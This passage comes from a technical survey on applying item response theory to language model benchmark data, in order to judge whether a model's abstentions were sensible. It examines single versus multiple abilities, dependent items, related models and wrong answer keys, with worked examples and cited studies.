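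Only one of these near misses uses a fitted P to decide when to hold back. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that predict whether a pupil will get the next mathematics question right and can pass doubtful cases to a teacher. They estimated each pupil's ability from 30 answers, with a and b fixed in advance, and withheld the 20% of predictions for which the two-parameter curve was closest to 50%. This raised the AUC of the remaining predictions by 0.41 to 0.46 percentage points. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. The gain was 2.0 to 2.4 points when they instead withheld the 20% of predictions for which the network's own output varied most as random parts of it were switched off.

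The comparison favours the network because the task was to detect the network's own errors, and because 30 answers give only a rough estimate of ability. But a language model deciding whether to answer also has to predict its own errors, and a judge with only the curve would have the weaker of the two signals.

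## Response data: is there one ability, and is difficulty the same for every model?

We can use a fitted curve to judge an abstention fairly only if its ability estimate applies to the question the model declined. Suppose a model has an ability of 1.5 in physics and −1 in music, which averages 0.25, and it faces one item in each subject, both with a = 1 and b = 0.

| | Physics item | Music item |
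|---|---|---|
| True chance of a right answer | 82% | 27% |
| Chance on a single scale (θ = 0.25) | 56% | 56% |
| Right decision at t = 0.5 | Answer | Abstain |
| Single scale's decision at t = 0.5 | Answer | Answer |
| Right decision at t = 0.75 | Answer | Abstain |
| Single scale's decision at t = 0.75 | Abstain | Abstain |

At a threshold of 0.5, the single scale counts an abstention on the music item as a mistake, although the model would have been wrong almost three times in four. At 0.75, the error is on the physics item instead, where a needless abstention counts as sensible. (A real fit to equal numbers of such items would put θ nearer 0.17, because it matches the total number of right answers, but the verdicts would be the same.) More items in the same mix would not help, because they would shrink the standard error around the wrong value and make the bad grades look more certain.

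How much damage this does depends on how much a model's ability differs between subjects, and on whether an item is equally hard for models with different origins. Large tables of model responses give some evidence on both.

### How to test for a single ability

Most tests for a single ability start from correlations. Suppose each pair of five benchmark scores has a correlation of 0.8. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix measure how much of the scores' total variance lies along each of five independent directions. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2 and the others are 0.2 each, so one direction accounts for 4.2/5 = 84% of the variance.

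Random scores also produce some eigenvalues above 1, especially with few models. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, accounts for this. The researcher generates many random tables of the same shape and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the one at the same rank in the random tables.

A factor model explains the correlations by a few hidden abilities, called factors. With one factor, a benchmark's loading is the correlation between its score and that factor. In an exploratory analysis, any item or benchmark may load on any factor. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items or benchmarks load on which factor, then checks how well that structure fits.

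Multidimensional IRT applies the same idea to single right-or-wrong answers. With two abilities, the two-parameter curve becomes

P = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂)).

A high value of one ability can make up for a low value of the other. If both slopes are 1 and both difficulties are 0, a model with abilities of 3 and −2 has the same 73% chance of answering correctly as a model with 0.5 on each. This may suit a problem that a model can solve by either calculation or recall, but it poorly describes a question about a name the model has never seen, because reasoning can't make up for the missing knowledge.

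Adding abilities to an item response model always improves its fit to the answers it was fitted on. Researchers therefore hide some cells of the response matrix, fit different item response models to the rest, and compare how well each predicts the hidden cells.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, ran several of these tests on HarmBench, a benchmark that scores whether models refuse harmful requests. They had results for 81 models on 398 items. When they compared the eigenvalues of the item correlations with those of random tables, several exceeded the random cutoff, where a single ability plus noise should have produced one. This check can overcount. Because the curves are S-shaped, items of similar difficulty tend to correlate more strongly with each other even when one ability drives everything. Stewart and colleagues treat it only as a screen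 and put more weight on prediction. They hid a fifth of the answers, five times over, with these results:

| Fitted model | Log-loss on hidden answers | Typical probability given to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, three-parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten unlabelled abilities | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
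| Three abilities, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, by topic of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

Log-loss penalizes giving low probability to the actual outcome. The last column shows it converted back into a probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes.

Comparing against the 63% makes extra abilities look more valuable than they are. The two-parameter model predicted much worse than the Rasch model, even though it contains the Rasch model as a special case. Much of its loss must therefore come from the difficulty of estimating 398 separate slopes with 81 models. Compared with the best one-ability fit, three abilities raised the typical probability from 72% to 77%. Much of that gain seems to come from 100 items that ask for song lyrics and other copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues dropped those items and separated direct requests from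 requests embedded in a longer scenario, extra abilities raised the typical probability by only about one percentage point, although it rose in all five splits. One ability was not enough for HarmBench, but the data were insufficient to determine how many are needed.

### Evidence for one ability

The broadest support for a single ability comes from benchmark totals. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Using parallel analysis, they kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

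However, the number of factors depends on which tests are included, because a factor analysis can only find abilities that its benchmarks test. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a set of visual pattern-completion puzzles. Scores on these correlated at just 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, although ten models is a small sample.

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared the general factor in language models with g, the general intelligence factor that psychologists extract from human test scores. The data covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the model-benchmark scores were missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with 40% to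 60% in typical human data.

Krakauer argues that this factor weakened as developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released later. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a second factor. And when Krakauer added the models to a single pool in order of release, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90% throughout.

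The paper makes a further argument for specialisation beneath the general factor. After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative. These negative correlations are largely a result of arithmetic, because the five benchmarks have almost equal loadings and what is left of each model's scores must therefore sum to nearly zero. If the leftovers vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), as did school arithmetic with coding (0.53). That looks like a real difference between two kinds of task, though it rests on 19 models.

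Much of the general factor reflects progress over time. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of Krakauer's five benchmarks, and removing that trend reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted factor models to results from a public leaderboard and found a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. Such a factor is still useful because large new models do know more than small old ones, but it is less useful for comparing two models of the same size and age that know different things.

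In any case, a dominant factor across benchmark scores does not show that one ability governs single facts, because totals average the facts away. Suppose that results on any two items correlate at only r = 0.05. Scores on two separate tests of n such items each will then correlate at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For n = 500 this is 0.96. The two tests would rank models almost identically, even though a right answer to one question barely predicts the answer to another. Total scores alone can't show whether the leftover variation on each item is noise or follows topics that some models know and others don't.

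Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, looked at single items instead. They wanted to shorten benchmarks, and part of their theory assumes a single ability, so they checked that assumption. They ran 20 models repeatedly on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU that also covers many subjects, sorted its questions by estimated difficulty, and plotted each model's success rate in that order. All 20 curves fell as the questions got harder, and the stronger models' curves fell later. Three other benchmarks showed the same pattern, which Huang and colleagues take as support for a single ability.

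The plots are weaker evidence for a single ability than they look. The difficulty values come from a fit that also gives every model and question five other coordinates, so a one-ability model did not produce the order. More importantly, the trend lines are moving averages, which can hide the presence of more than one ability. If a test had equal numbers of physics and music questions at every difficulty, the model from the opening example, which is strong in physics and weak in music, would have the same falling curve as a model with those strengths swapped. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that a benchmark of half language and half mathematics questions would break the one-ability assumption, but a moving average over the mixed questions would not reveal this.

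### Evidence for several abilities

*BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in September 2026, applies multidimensional IRT to the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with over 34,000 questions. It found two dominant dimensions without any information about what each benchmark was for. Ai2 identifies them as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis.

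BenchMIRT's two dimensions, reasoning and safety, are good evidence that one number cannot cover everything a benchmark collection measures, but they are less useful for dividing up knowledge. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, so there were plenty of items to support a safety dimension. The other six, which include MMLU-Pro and the science benchmark GPQA, mostly tracked the reasoning dimension. For factual questions, BenchMIRT therefore supports a single ability more than its two dimensions suggest.

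*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest table for comparing subjects, taken from an archived leaderboard. The table records the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU items in 56 subjects. Models that did well in one subject generally did well in the others. The correlations between subject scores had a median of 0.916 but ranged from 0.489 to 0.991.

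We can use these correlations to estimate roughly how often gaps like the one in the physics and music example occur. If we treat them as correlations between abilities that each have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between a model's abilities in two subjects has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). At the median correlation, that is 0.41. With a gap of that size, a single ability halfway between the two would misstate the chance of success in each subject by about 5 percentage points, for items with a = 1 and a chance near 50%. For the least correlated pair of subjects, the standard deviation is 1.01 and the error is about 12 points. A gap of 2.5, as in the example, would be rare even for that pair.

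So within this pool, a single scale would usually give the right verdict unless P was close to the threshold. But only about 2% of the models came from the official accounts of major developers. The rest were community variants, such as fine-tuned or merged versions of a small number of base models, and variants of one base share most of their training data. Models that different companies trained from scratch could have more uneven knowledge, and the leaderboard has few of them. On the other hand, some subjects have fewer than 100 items, and the noise in such short tests makes the measured correlations lower than the true ones.

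One remedy is to estimate a separate ability for each subject. In the best case, where a = 1 and the model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, the standard error is 0.21 for the smallest MMLU subject (91 items) and 0.15 for a subject of median length (173 items). That is precise enough to detect a large gap, though real items will give larger errors. Xie and colleagues improve on separate fits by estimating all the subject abilities together, with a penalty for departing from a general trait. The penalty makes the estimates steadier on average, but it also pulls the estimate for a subject the model really doesn't know towards the model's general level. Those are the subjects where abstaining is most likely to be sound.

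In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, Huang and Gu (2026) develop a way to fit several factors to a table with many empty cells and to put a confidence band around the expected result in each empty cell. They apply it to language model evaluation. A judge would want such a band for a declined question, but their theory assumes that cells are missing completely at random, which is not true of questions that a model declined.

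A more radical proposal drops the ordinary difficulty scale. Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory*, represent each model and each question as an arrow in a shared space. The direction of a question's arrow reflects its topic and the length reflects its difficulty. The formula is

P = σ(projection − length),

where the projection is how far the model's arrow reaches along the question's direction. Suppose one axis stands for physics and another for music, and our uneven model's arrow reaches 1.5 along the first and −1 along the second. It would have a 62% chance on a physics question of length 1 and a 12% chance on a music question of the same length. In the actual system, called JE-IRT, the axes have no such labels. A neural network computes each question's arrow from its text, which lets the method make predictions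 for questions that no model has answered yet.

Yao and colleagues fitted JE-IRT to the results of 112 models on 10 benchmarks. Its accuracy on test questions rose with the number of dimensions up to about 256. This suggests that topic carries information that a single θ doesn't capture. It doesn't mean that models have 256 abilities, since the dimensions also have to represent the content of the questions.

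Their direct arguments against a single ability are of mixed quality. One is that stronger models often miss questions that weaker models get right, which they show with school mathematics problems. This rules out a strict ranking, where every model solves everything that weaker models solve, but it is compatible with IRT, which only gives each model a probability of answering correctly. Even if the Rasch model were perfectly accurate, a model with an ability of 1 would miss 27% of the items that a model with an ability of 0.5 gets right, if all the items had b = 0.

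The other argument, based on item slopes, is harder to dismiss. When Yao and colleagues fitted two-parameter curves without restricting the slopes, many items had slopes that were near zero or negative. A negative slope means that abler models do worse on the item. With only 112 models, some of these slopes will be due to chance, and others may come from wrong answer keys. But a topic on which otherwise weak models are strong would produce the same slopes, and for such items the overall θ shifts the estimate of P in the wrong direction.

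Present evidence suggests that factual knowledge is best described as a strong general ability plus smaller abilities in particular subjects. A judge with enough items should fit the subject abilities too. However, no fixed list of subjects will capture all the variation in what a model knows, because physics can be divided into optics and mechanics, and a model can know one physicist's birthplace but not another's.

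### Knowledge and willingness to answer

Bacci and Bartolucci modeled each test taker as having two traits, an ability and a tendency to respond. Describing language models requires both traits only if the two don't simply rise and fall together from one model to the next.

In the closest large study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark separately, which gave each of the 192 models up to eight ability estimates. They ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every item.

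One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Three factors explained 77%:

- *Refusal strictness.* Models that refused more harmful requests on two of the benchmarks also refused more harmless requests that merely looked harmful. Ability on the benchmark that rewards answering the harmless ones correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on those two.
- *Truthfulness.* This factor rests on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and on Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests.
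- *Contextual harm.* Two further benchmarks define this factor, which correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

(The count of three is not completely firm. A second version of parallel analysis kept only two.)

The correlation between models' truthfulness and refusal strictness was 0.01. If the tendency to say "I don't know" is also nearly uncorrelated with truthfulness, then scoring abstentions as wrong answers combines two unrelated traits into one θ.

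That is far from certain, because these are policy refusals, which may not reflect the caution that makes a model decline a question about an obscure composer. The truthfulness factor is also an odd measure of knowledge, because one of its two benchmarks consists of requests that a model should refuse. The result suggests but does not show that willingness to answer is separate from knowledge.

Some safety items can't distinguish a model that refuses from one that lacks the knowledge. A model passes HarmBench's copyright items by not reproducing the protected text, whether it refuses or never memorised the text. Stewart and colleagues think that memorisation matters more, which would explain why these items stood apart from the rest. WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, has the same problem in the version that Ai2 used, which counts both refusing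 and failing to supply the knowledge as the desired response. Models with stronger general reasoning got lower scores on it. If these items were included in a matrix of right and wrong answers, a model could be marked right because it lacked the knowledge.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested how reliable item parameters are when estimated from a pool of this size. They split the models into two halves at random, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half. In the other half, those items kept on average only 28% of their slope on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. An item that happens to divide a small group of models perfectly will get a very steep slope, because a steeper curve always fits it better. Priors that discouraged extreme values (a form of regularization) raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

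Choosing the 25 steepest items also favors items whose slopes were overestimated by chance, so a typical item would have kept more of its slope. Still, exaggerated slopes lead to overconfident verdicts. Suppose the fit gives an item a slope of 3.6 when the true slope is 1, about 28% of the estimate. For a model half a unit below the item's difficulty, the fitted curve gives a 14% chance of success, while the true chance is 38%. With a light penalty for mistakes, say t = 0.25, the judge would approve an abstention when the model should have answered.

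### Whether an item is equally hard for every model

Invariance fails most obviously for questions about events after a model's training data ends. Such a question could be easy for every recent model and nearly impossible for an older one, even if the older model does well on other questions. Because the older model has a high ability (θ) and the question has a low difficulty (b), the fitted curve would wrongly predict that the model is likely to answer correctly.

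Differential item functioning, where an item's difficulty differs between models of the same ability, is closely related to missing abilities. Suppose one company's models are better at chemistry than their overall ability θ implies, by an amount s. Their chance of answering a chemistry item of difficulty b correctly depends on (θ + s) − b, which equals θ − (b − s). We can say either that these models have extra ability in chemistry or that chemistry items are easier for them. A fit with one ability can only represent the second, so the extra ability will show up as differential item functioning.

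Something like this appears in HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models using the Mantel-Haenszel method, which groups models of similar ability and tests, for each item, whether one company's models pass more often than the other's within the same group. To avoid false alarms across 398 items, they simulated 5,000 tables with no company differences and flagged an item only if its statistic was larger than a simulated table would normally produce on any item.

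When Stewart and colleagues matched the models on a single overall ability, 13 items differed in difficulty between the companies. Only 1 did when they matched the models separately for direct requests, requests embedded in a scenario, and copyright requests. A second method gave 17 and 2. Most of the apparent differences in difficulty may therefore have come from combining several behaviours into one score. But they caution that the narrower abilities are measured with the same items being tested, so matching on them can hide a genuine difference between the companies.

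The groups are also small. If 80% of one company's 21 models and 50% of the other's 11 passed an item, the difference would be less than two standard errors, well short of a cutoff designed for hundreds of items. A low number of flags is therefore weak evidence of invariance. Models from one company also share data and training methods, so they are not independent test takers, which could inflate the differences found under the single score. A comparison of closed models with open ones produced no flags, even though the closed models had a much higher average score (0.776 against 0.507). A gap in average score doesn't produce flags by itself, because the method tests for differences that remain after matching on ability.

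HarmBench measures refusals, but to study abstention we need data on factual knowledge. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) come closer in *The Masked Advantage*. They asked roughly 80 models the same multiple-choice questions in English and in a local language, for 13 languages. Some questions were about local culture and others had no particular cultural content. They fitted a Rasch model in which each question had the same difficulty in both languages, but each model had a separate ability for each combination of language and question type.

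On questions without cultural content, the models did better in English than in any other language tested, by an average of 0.79 units of ability. This gap reflects how well they handle each language. On cultural questions, the results were mixed. To isolate access to cultural knowledge, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the gap on non-cultural questions from the gap on cultural ones. After this correction, the local language had the advantage in 98% of model-locale combinations.

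The advantage was larger for models from the region concerned. For Chinese models working in Chinese, it was 0.70 larger than for other models, and the gaps for Arabic and French were 0.60 and 0.30. A shift of 0.70 raises a 50% chance of a correct answer to 67%. This is indirect evidence that the difficulty of a factual question, relative to other questions, depends on where a model comes from. The advantage measures how much better a model does in one language than in another, so a model could show a large advantage because it is unusually poor at retrieving the same facts in English.

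It also depends on translation leaving a question's difficulty unchanged, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. Native speakers checked the English versions and removed poor ones, but even a good translation can make a question harder, for instance by turning a familiar name into an unfamiliar spelling. If translation did this more often to cultural questions, models would appear to have better access to knowledge in the local language. This would not so easily explain why models from the region showed a larger advantage than other models on the same questions.

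Calibrating the items separately for each model family would account for such shifts, but most families have far too few models. The lowest possible standard error for an item's difficulty is 0.44 with 21 models and 0.60 with 11, so a shift of 0.70 on a single question would be hard to tell from noise.

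## Response data: related questions, related models and wrong answer keys

The standard errors given so far treat every answer as independent evidence. But a model's answers to two questions about the same battle provide overlapping evidence about ability, and so do two models' answers to one question if the models share a base. Either kind of overlap makes the fitted boundary look more precise than it is. A wrong answer key affects fewer questions but does more harm to each, since it can reverse the judgment of whether a model was right to abstain.

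### How questions become related without memory

When people take a test, questions can become related through item chaining, the psychometrician Wendy Yen's term for one question building on the previous one. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) describes a clear case in a test for astronomy students, where knowing the answer to Item 18 made a right answer to Item 19 more likely.

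A language model usually gets each benchmark question in a fresh session, so it can't chain answers in this way. Its answers can still be related because they all come from the same trained network. As in the battle example, a model tends to know or miss facts from a single web page together. Questions on a shared passage go wrong together if the model misreads it, and a reworded copy of a question tests the same knowledge twice. A model that often leaves out the final letter an automatic grader looks for can also lose marks on any question in that format, even when it knows the answer.

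A model's answers to leaked test questions can be related even when the questions have nothing else in common. Suppose a test has 100 items, all with a = 1 and b = 0. A model memorised the answers to 20 of them in training and has a 50% chance on each of the others. Its expected score is 60, which corresponds to an ability of about 0.4. Its predicted chance on a fresh item with the same parameters is then 60%, although its true chance is 50%. At t = 0.55, a judge using that prediction would call a sensible abstention on the fresh item a mistake.

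### Yen's Q3

Yen's Q3 statistic measures how closely two items are related after we account for ability. If the fitted curve gives a model a 70% chance on an item, the residual is 0.3 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all test takers. It should be close to zero if the items have only the fitted ability in common. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) notes that researchers have used a wide range of thresholds but commonly examine pairs above 0.2.

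The chained pair in the astronomy test had a Q3 of 0.51. If a test taker has a 50% chance of getting each of two items right, a residual correlation of that size means that a right answer on one raises the chance on the other to about 75%, and a wrong answer lowers it to about 25%. So if a model answered one question of such a pair and abstained on the other, its result on the first is good evidence of how it would have done on the second, and a judge who reads P off the curve ignores that evidence.

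*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found a mean Q3 of 0.004 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending for a short passage, and 0.002 on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. About 1% of HellaSwag question pairs and 0.2% of GSM8K pairs had an adjusted Q3 above 0.20. The paper concludes that local independence holds reasonably well and attributes the exceptions to shared templates or overlapping topics.

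That is good evidence against dependence throughout a benchmark, but weak evidence against duplicates. A benchmark of 1,000 items could consist of 250 questions in four copies each. Only 1,500 of its 499,500 pairs of items, or 0.3%, would be pairs of copies. Every item would have three duplicates, but the share of dependent pairs would still be below the 1% found on HellaSwag.

In a small pool of models, by contrast, unrelated pairs of items can look related by chance. With 100 models, about 2% of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.20 by chance alone. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies IRT to criteria for grading models' outputs, simulates data that satisfy local independence exactly, runs them through the same fitting procedure, and sets the threshold at the level that 5% of the simulated pairs exceed. When it computes residuals for a pair of items, it estimates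 ability from the other items only.

A pair of items that exceeds such a threshold may still not be the source of the problem. In their review of IRT, Chen and colleagues point out that the null hypothesis of these tests is that the fitted model holds for all items. A high value for one pair can therefore reflect a problem elsewhere in the fit.

### Forty answers or ten

Suppose a model answers 40 items, each with a = 1.5 and an even chance of success. Each item gives an information of 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625. If the 40 items are really ten questions in four copies each, and the model gives the same result on every copy, the last 30 answers add nothing. Consider a declined item with the same slope and a difficulty half a unit above the model's estimated ability, so that P is 32%:

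| | 40 separate items | 10 items in four copies |
|---|---|---|
| Information about ability | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| Standard error of ability | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Range for P (two standard errors either way) | 20% to 47% | 12% to 63% |
| Verdict on the abstention at t = 0.5 | Sensible | Too close to call |

The software would report the first column in both cases, so the boundary would look twice as sharp as it is.

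Real items are rarely exact copies. If items come in groups of m and the residuals within a group correlate at r, the true variance of the ability estimate is about

1 + (m − 1)r

times the reported one. For groups of four with r = 0.2, that is 1.6, which makes the standard error 26% larger. For groups of 50 with r = 0.05, it is 3.45, and the standard error is 86% larger, although a typical pair would be far below the usual threshold. A weak habit that affects every question in one format can therefore do nearly as much damage as a benchmark full of duplicates.

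Copies also distort the slopes. Success on one copy strongly predicts success on the others, so in a short test the fitted ability drifts towards whatever the copies have in common, and the copies get steep slopes. A procedure that picks items by their information will then favour them. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) choose grading criteria by their information, giving less credit for information at ability levels already covered. They prove that their selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible value, but the proof requires local independence, and they leave the Q3 check to future work.

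The simplest remedy is to delete copies. For the astronomy test, the researchers combined each strongly dependent pair into a single item with several score levels. This suits a test of people's overall understanding, but it's awkward for abstention, because each question a model might decline no longer has its own curve. Another option is to give each group of related items its own factor. Researchers can also model the links between items directly, as Chen and colleagues describe in their review, but 1,000 items have nearly half a million possible links, far more than researchers could estimate from the responses of a hundred or so models.

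### What remains across six benchmarks

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of these dependences in language models. It uses results for 4,287 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. The leaderboard's six benchmarks are MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH Level 5 (competition problems), BBH (a mixture of hard reasoning tasks), MuSR (reasoning over stories) and IFEval (following precise instructions). They have over 20,000 items, too many to fit at once, so the researchers drew a small sample from each benchmark, 400 times in all, and pooled the results.

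They compared six accounts of how the abilities behind the answers are organised. RMSEA measures misfit relative to the statistical model's complexity, and SRMR is roughly the average gap between observed and predicted correlations. Lower values of both indicate a better fit.

| Structure | What it assumes | RMSEA | SRMR | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.090 | 0.215 | 0.95 |
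| One general factor | A single ability behind every item | 0.059 | 0.131 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, freely correlated | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark | 0.049 | 0.113 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, with correlated benchmark abilities | 0.043 | 0.096 | 0.77 |

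The bifactor structure did better than the single general factor on every measure, and likelihood tests favoured it in every sample of items. The correlated bifactor structure reproduced the correlations even better but predicted held-out answers much worse, which suggests overfitting. Hardy and colleagues therefore prefer the plain bifactor structure.

They tested how much of the bifactor's advantage comes from the benchmarks being real groupings by shuffling items between benchmarks at random and refitting the structures. The bifactor's SRMR rose from 0.113 to 0.125, still slightly better than the single factor's 0.131. So about a third of its improvement over the single factor on this measure came from flexibility alone. The benchmark labels carry information, but they don't account for all the ways items are related.

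Five of the six structures meet the conventional limit for good fit on RMSEA (0.06), but none meets the limit on SRMR (0.08). Hardy and colleagues warn against relying on such limits, which come from studies with a few hundred respondents and fewer than 30 items.

In their more telling test, they estimated how much residual correlation the data would support for each pair of items if the statistical model allowed any. Some dependence remained under all six structures. Items from different benchmarks were generally more strongly correlated than any of the structures predicted. The clearest exceptions were pairs of one MuSR item and one IFEval item, which were less strongly correlated than predicted. Hardy and colleagues suspect that some training practices that improve instruction following make models worse at MuSR's kind of reasoning.

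A shared habit could produce the leftover correlation. Suppose models differ in some trait z that the fit omits, such as how reliably they follow the answer format, and z affects items j and k with weights wⱼ and wₖ. The two items then have an extra covariance of wⱼwₖ times the variance of z, even if their content is unrelated. Duplicate questions are unlikely to explain much of the correlation the study found, because two copies of a question from a benchmark of thousands would seldom land in the same small sample. Broad habits or missing abilities are more plausible causes. The small sample also means that the study provides little evidence about duplicates within a benchmark, which may add to the problem.

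Bifactor models, the preferred structure, tend to exaggerate the general factor when fitted to human data and to absorb local dependence into the specific factors. Nobody has yet studied whether this also happens with language models. If it does, some of the "benchmark abilities" reflect only a shared question format.

The MMLU-Pro result is the closest to factual knowledge. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of 1.05 units in general ability and a further 0.52 units in the ability specific to MMLU-Pro. If the MMLU-Pro increase reflects knowledge, a single scale would understate what large models know and make some of their abstentions look more justified than they were. But this evidence is weak because the samples measured the MMLU-Pro ability with a reliability of only about 0.3.

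### Related models

Models built from one another break the assumption that test takers respond independently. Hardy and colleagues' leaderboard has many fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies of a few base models. They call this pseudo-replication, because it counts one training history many times. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can have the same effect between models from different companies, and a leaderboard may not record it.

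Related models mainly distort the estimates of item difficulty. Suppose 20 unrelated models all have an ability of 0, and ten of them get an item right, so its difficulty is b = 0. Hobbyists then publish 60 fine-tunes of one model that gets the item wrong, and the fine-tunes get it wrong too. Now 10 of 80 models get the item right, and the fitted difficulty rises to 1.95. For an unrelated model with an ability of 1, the predicted chance of success falls from 73% to 28%, which reverses the verdict at t = 0.5. The reported standard error of the difficulty would be 0.34, so the wrong value would look reliable. If the base model and its fine-tunes had got the item right, the fitted difficulty would have been far too low instead.

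More models of the same kind do not help much. If shared training makes any two models' results on an item correlate at r, after allowing for their abilities and the item's difficulty for models in general, then n models are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.05, 114 models are worth 17, and 4,000 are worth just under 20.

Hardy and colleagues found that the account that submitted a model explained 8.6% of the variance in benchmark scores, while the model's architecture explained 4.2% and its type of tuning 1.9%. The account is only a rough proxy for unrecorded choices of data and training method, and they don't treat it as a cause. But the figures suggest that keeping one model per architecture would leave much of the dependence between models. When they adjusted their measure of general ability for size, tuning and contributor, only one of the roughly 40 models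 in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although the overall order changed much less. Estimates of the hardest items' difficulty depend most on the strongest models, so errors in measuring those models' ability also affect those estimates.

Their adjustment gives each contributor a random effect on each ability, which accounts for related models being similarly strong. It does not account for a family of models that all lack one particular fact, because the curves still treat two related models' answers to an item as independent once their abilities are known. The 60 fine-tunes above would therefore distort the adjusted model's estimates too.

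Another remedy is to drop models whose answers are too similar. For the audit in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel chose 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more, and the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. This limit is loose, because two models that each get half the items right and correlate at 0.78 are both right or both wrong on 89% of the items.

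The correlation between two models' answers also depends on the mix of items in the test, so the cut-off is an unreliable check on whether the models are related. If models of some ability have a 95% chance on half the items and a 5% chance on the rest, two unrelated models of that ability will correlate at 0.81, and the rule would drop one of them. On a test where they have a 50% chance on every item, even closely related models could pass. Correlating residuals instead of raw answers would remove this effect. Land and Bikel accept that their 114 models amount to fewer independent ones. Stricter pruning would reduce the overlap but leave fewer models for estimating each item's parameters, and those estimates are already unstable in small pools.

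A judge could also refit the difficulties several times, leaving out a different model family each time. If leaving out any one family changes a verdict, that verdict should count as too close to call. This check can only account for known relationships between models.

### When the answer key is wrong

If an item's key names the wrong option, the best models will "fail" it most consistently, and it will look too hard for all of them, like the Mars question with an invented date as its key. If a strong model declines to answer, it gets a low P and abstaining looks wise, even though it would have answered correctly. A strong model that answers appears to have made an error. Asking again without the option to abstain does not help, because the forced answer is graded against the same key.

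Wrong keys are rare in most factual benchmarks, but they are concentrated among the items a model appears to get wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys. A model that truly answers 90% of questions correctly will miss 95 of the 950 sound items and be marked wrong on nearly all of the other 50, so about a third of its apparent errors are errors in the key. For a model that answers 98% correctly, the share is over 70%, so the boundary that the matrix records for a very strong model may consist largely of wrong keys.

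Land and Bikel used IRT to look for such items. Their 20,986 items came from seven benchmarks. Three contain factual or mathematical multiple-choice questions, and four require choosing the best of several replies to a prompt. They set aside items on which all the generative models gave the same answer or the most common answer was tied or invalid, leaving 19,164.

The audit ran in two stages. They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which success went with good results elsewhere in the same subset, so that badly keyed items had little influence on the scale. Then they held the abilities fixed and fitted each item's four-parameter curve separately, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. With d = 1, the curve rises with ability as usual. With d = 0, the general formula becomes

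P = c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))),

which starts near c for weak models and falls towards zero for strong ones. With c = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 0, a model with an ability of −1 agrees with the key 44% of the time, and a model with an ability of 1 only 6% of the time. If the falling curve makes the observed answers more probable than the rising one, the item is suspect, and the size of the difference gives its place in the queue for review.

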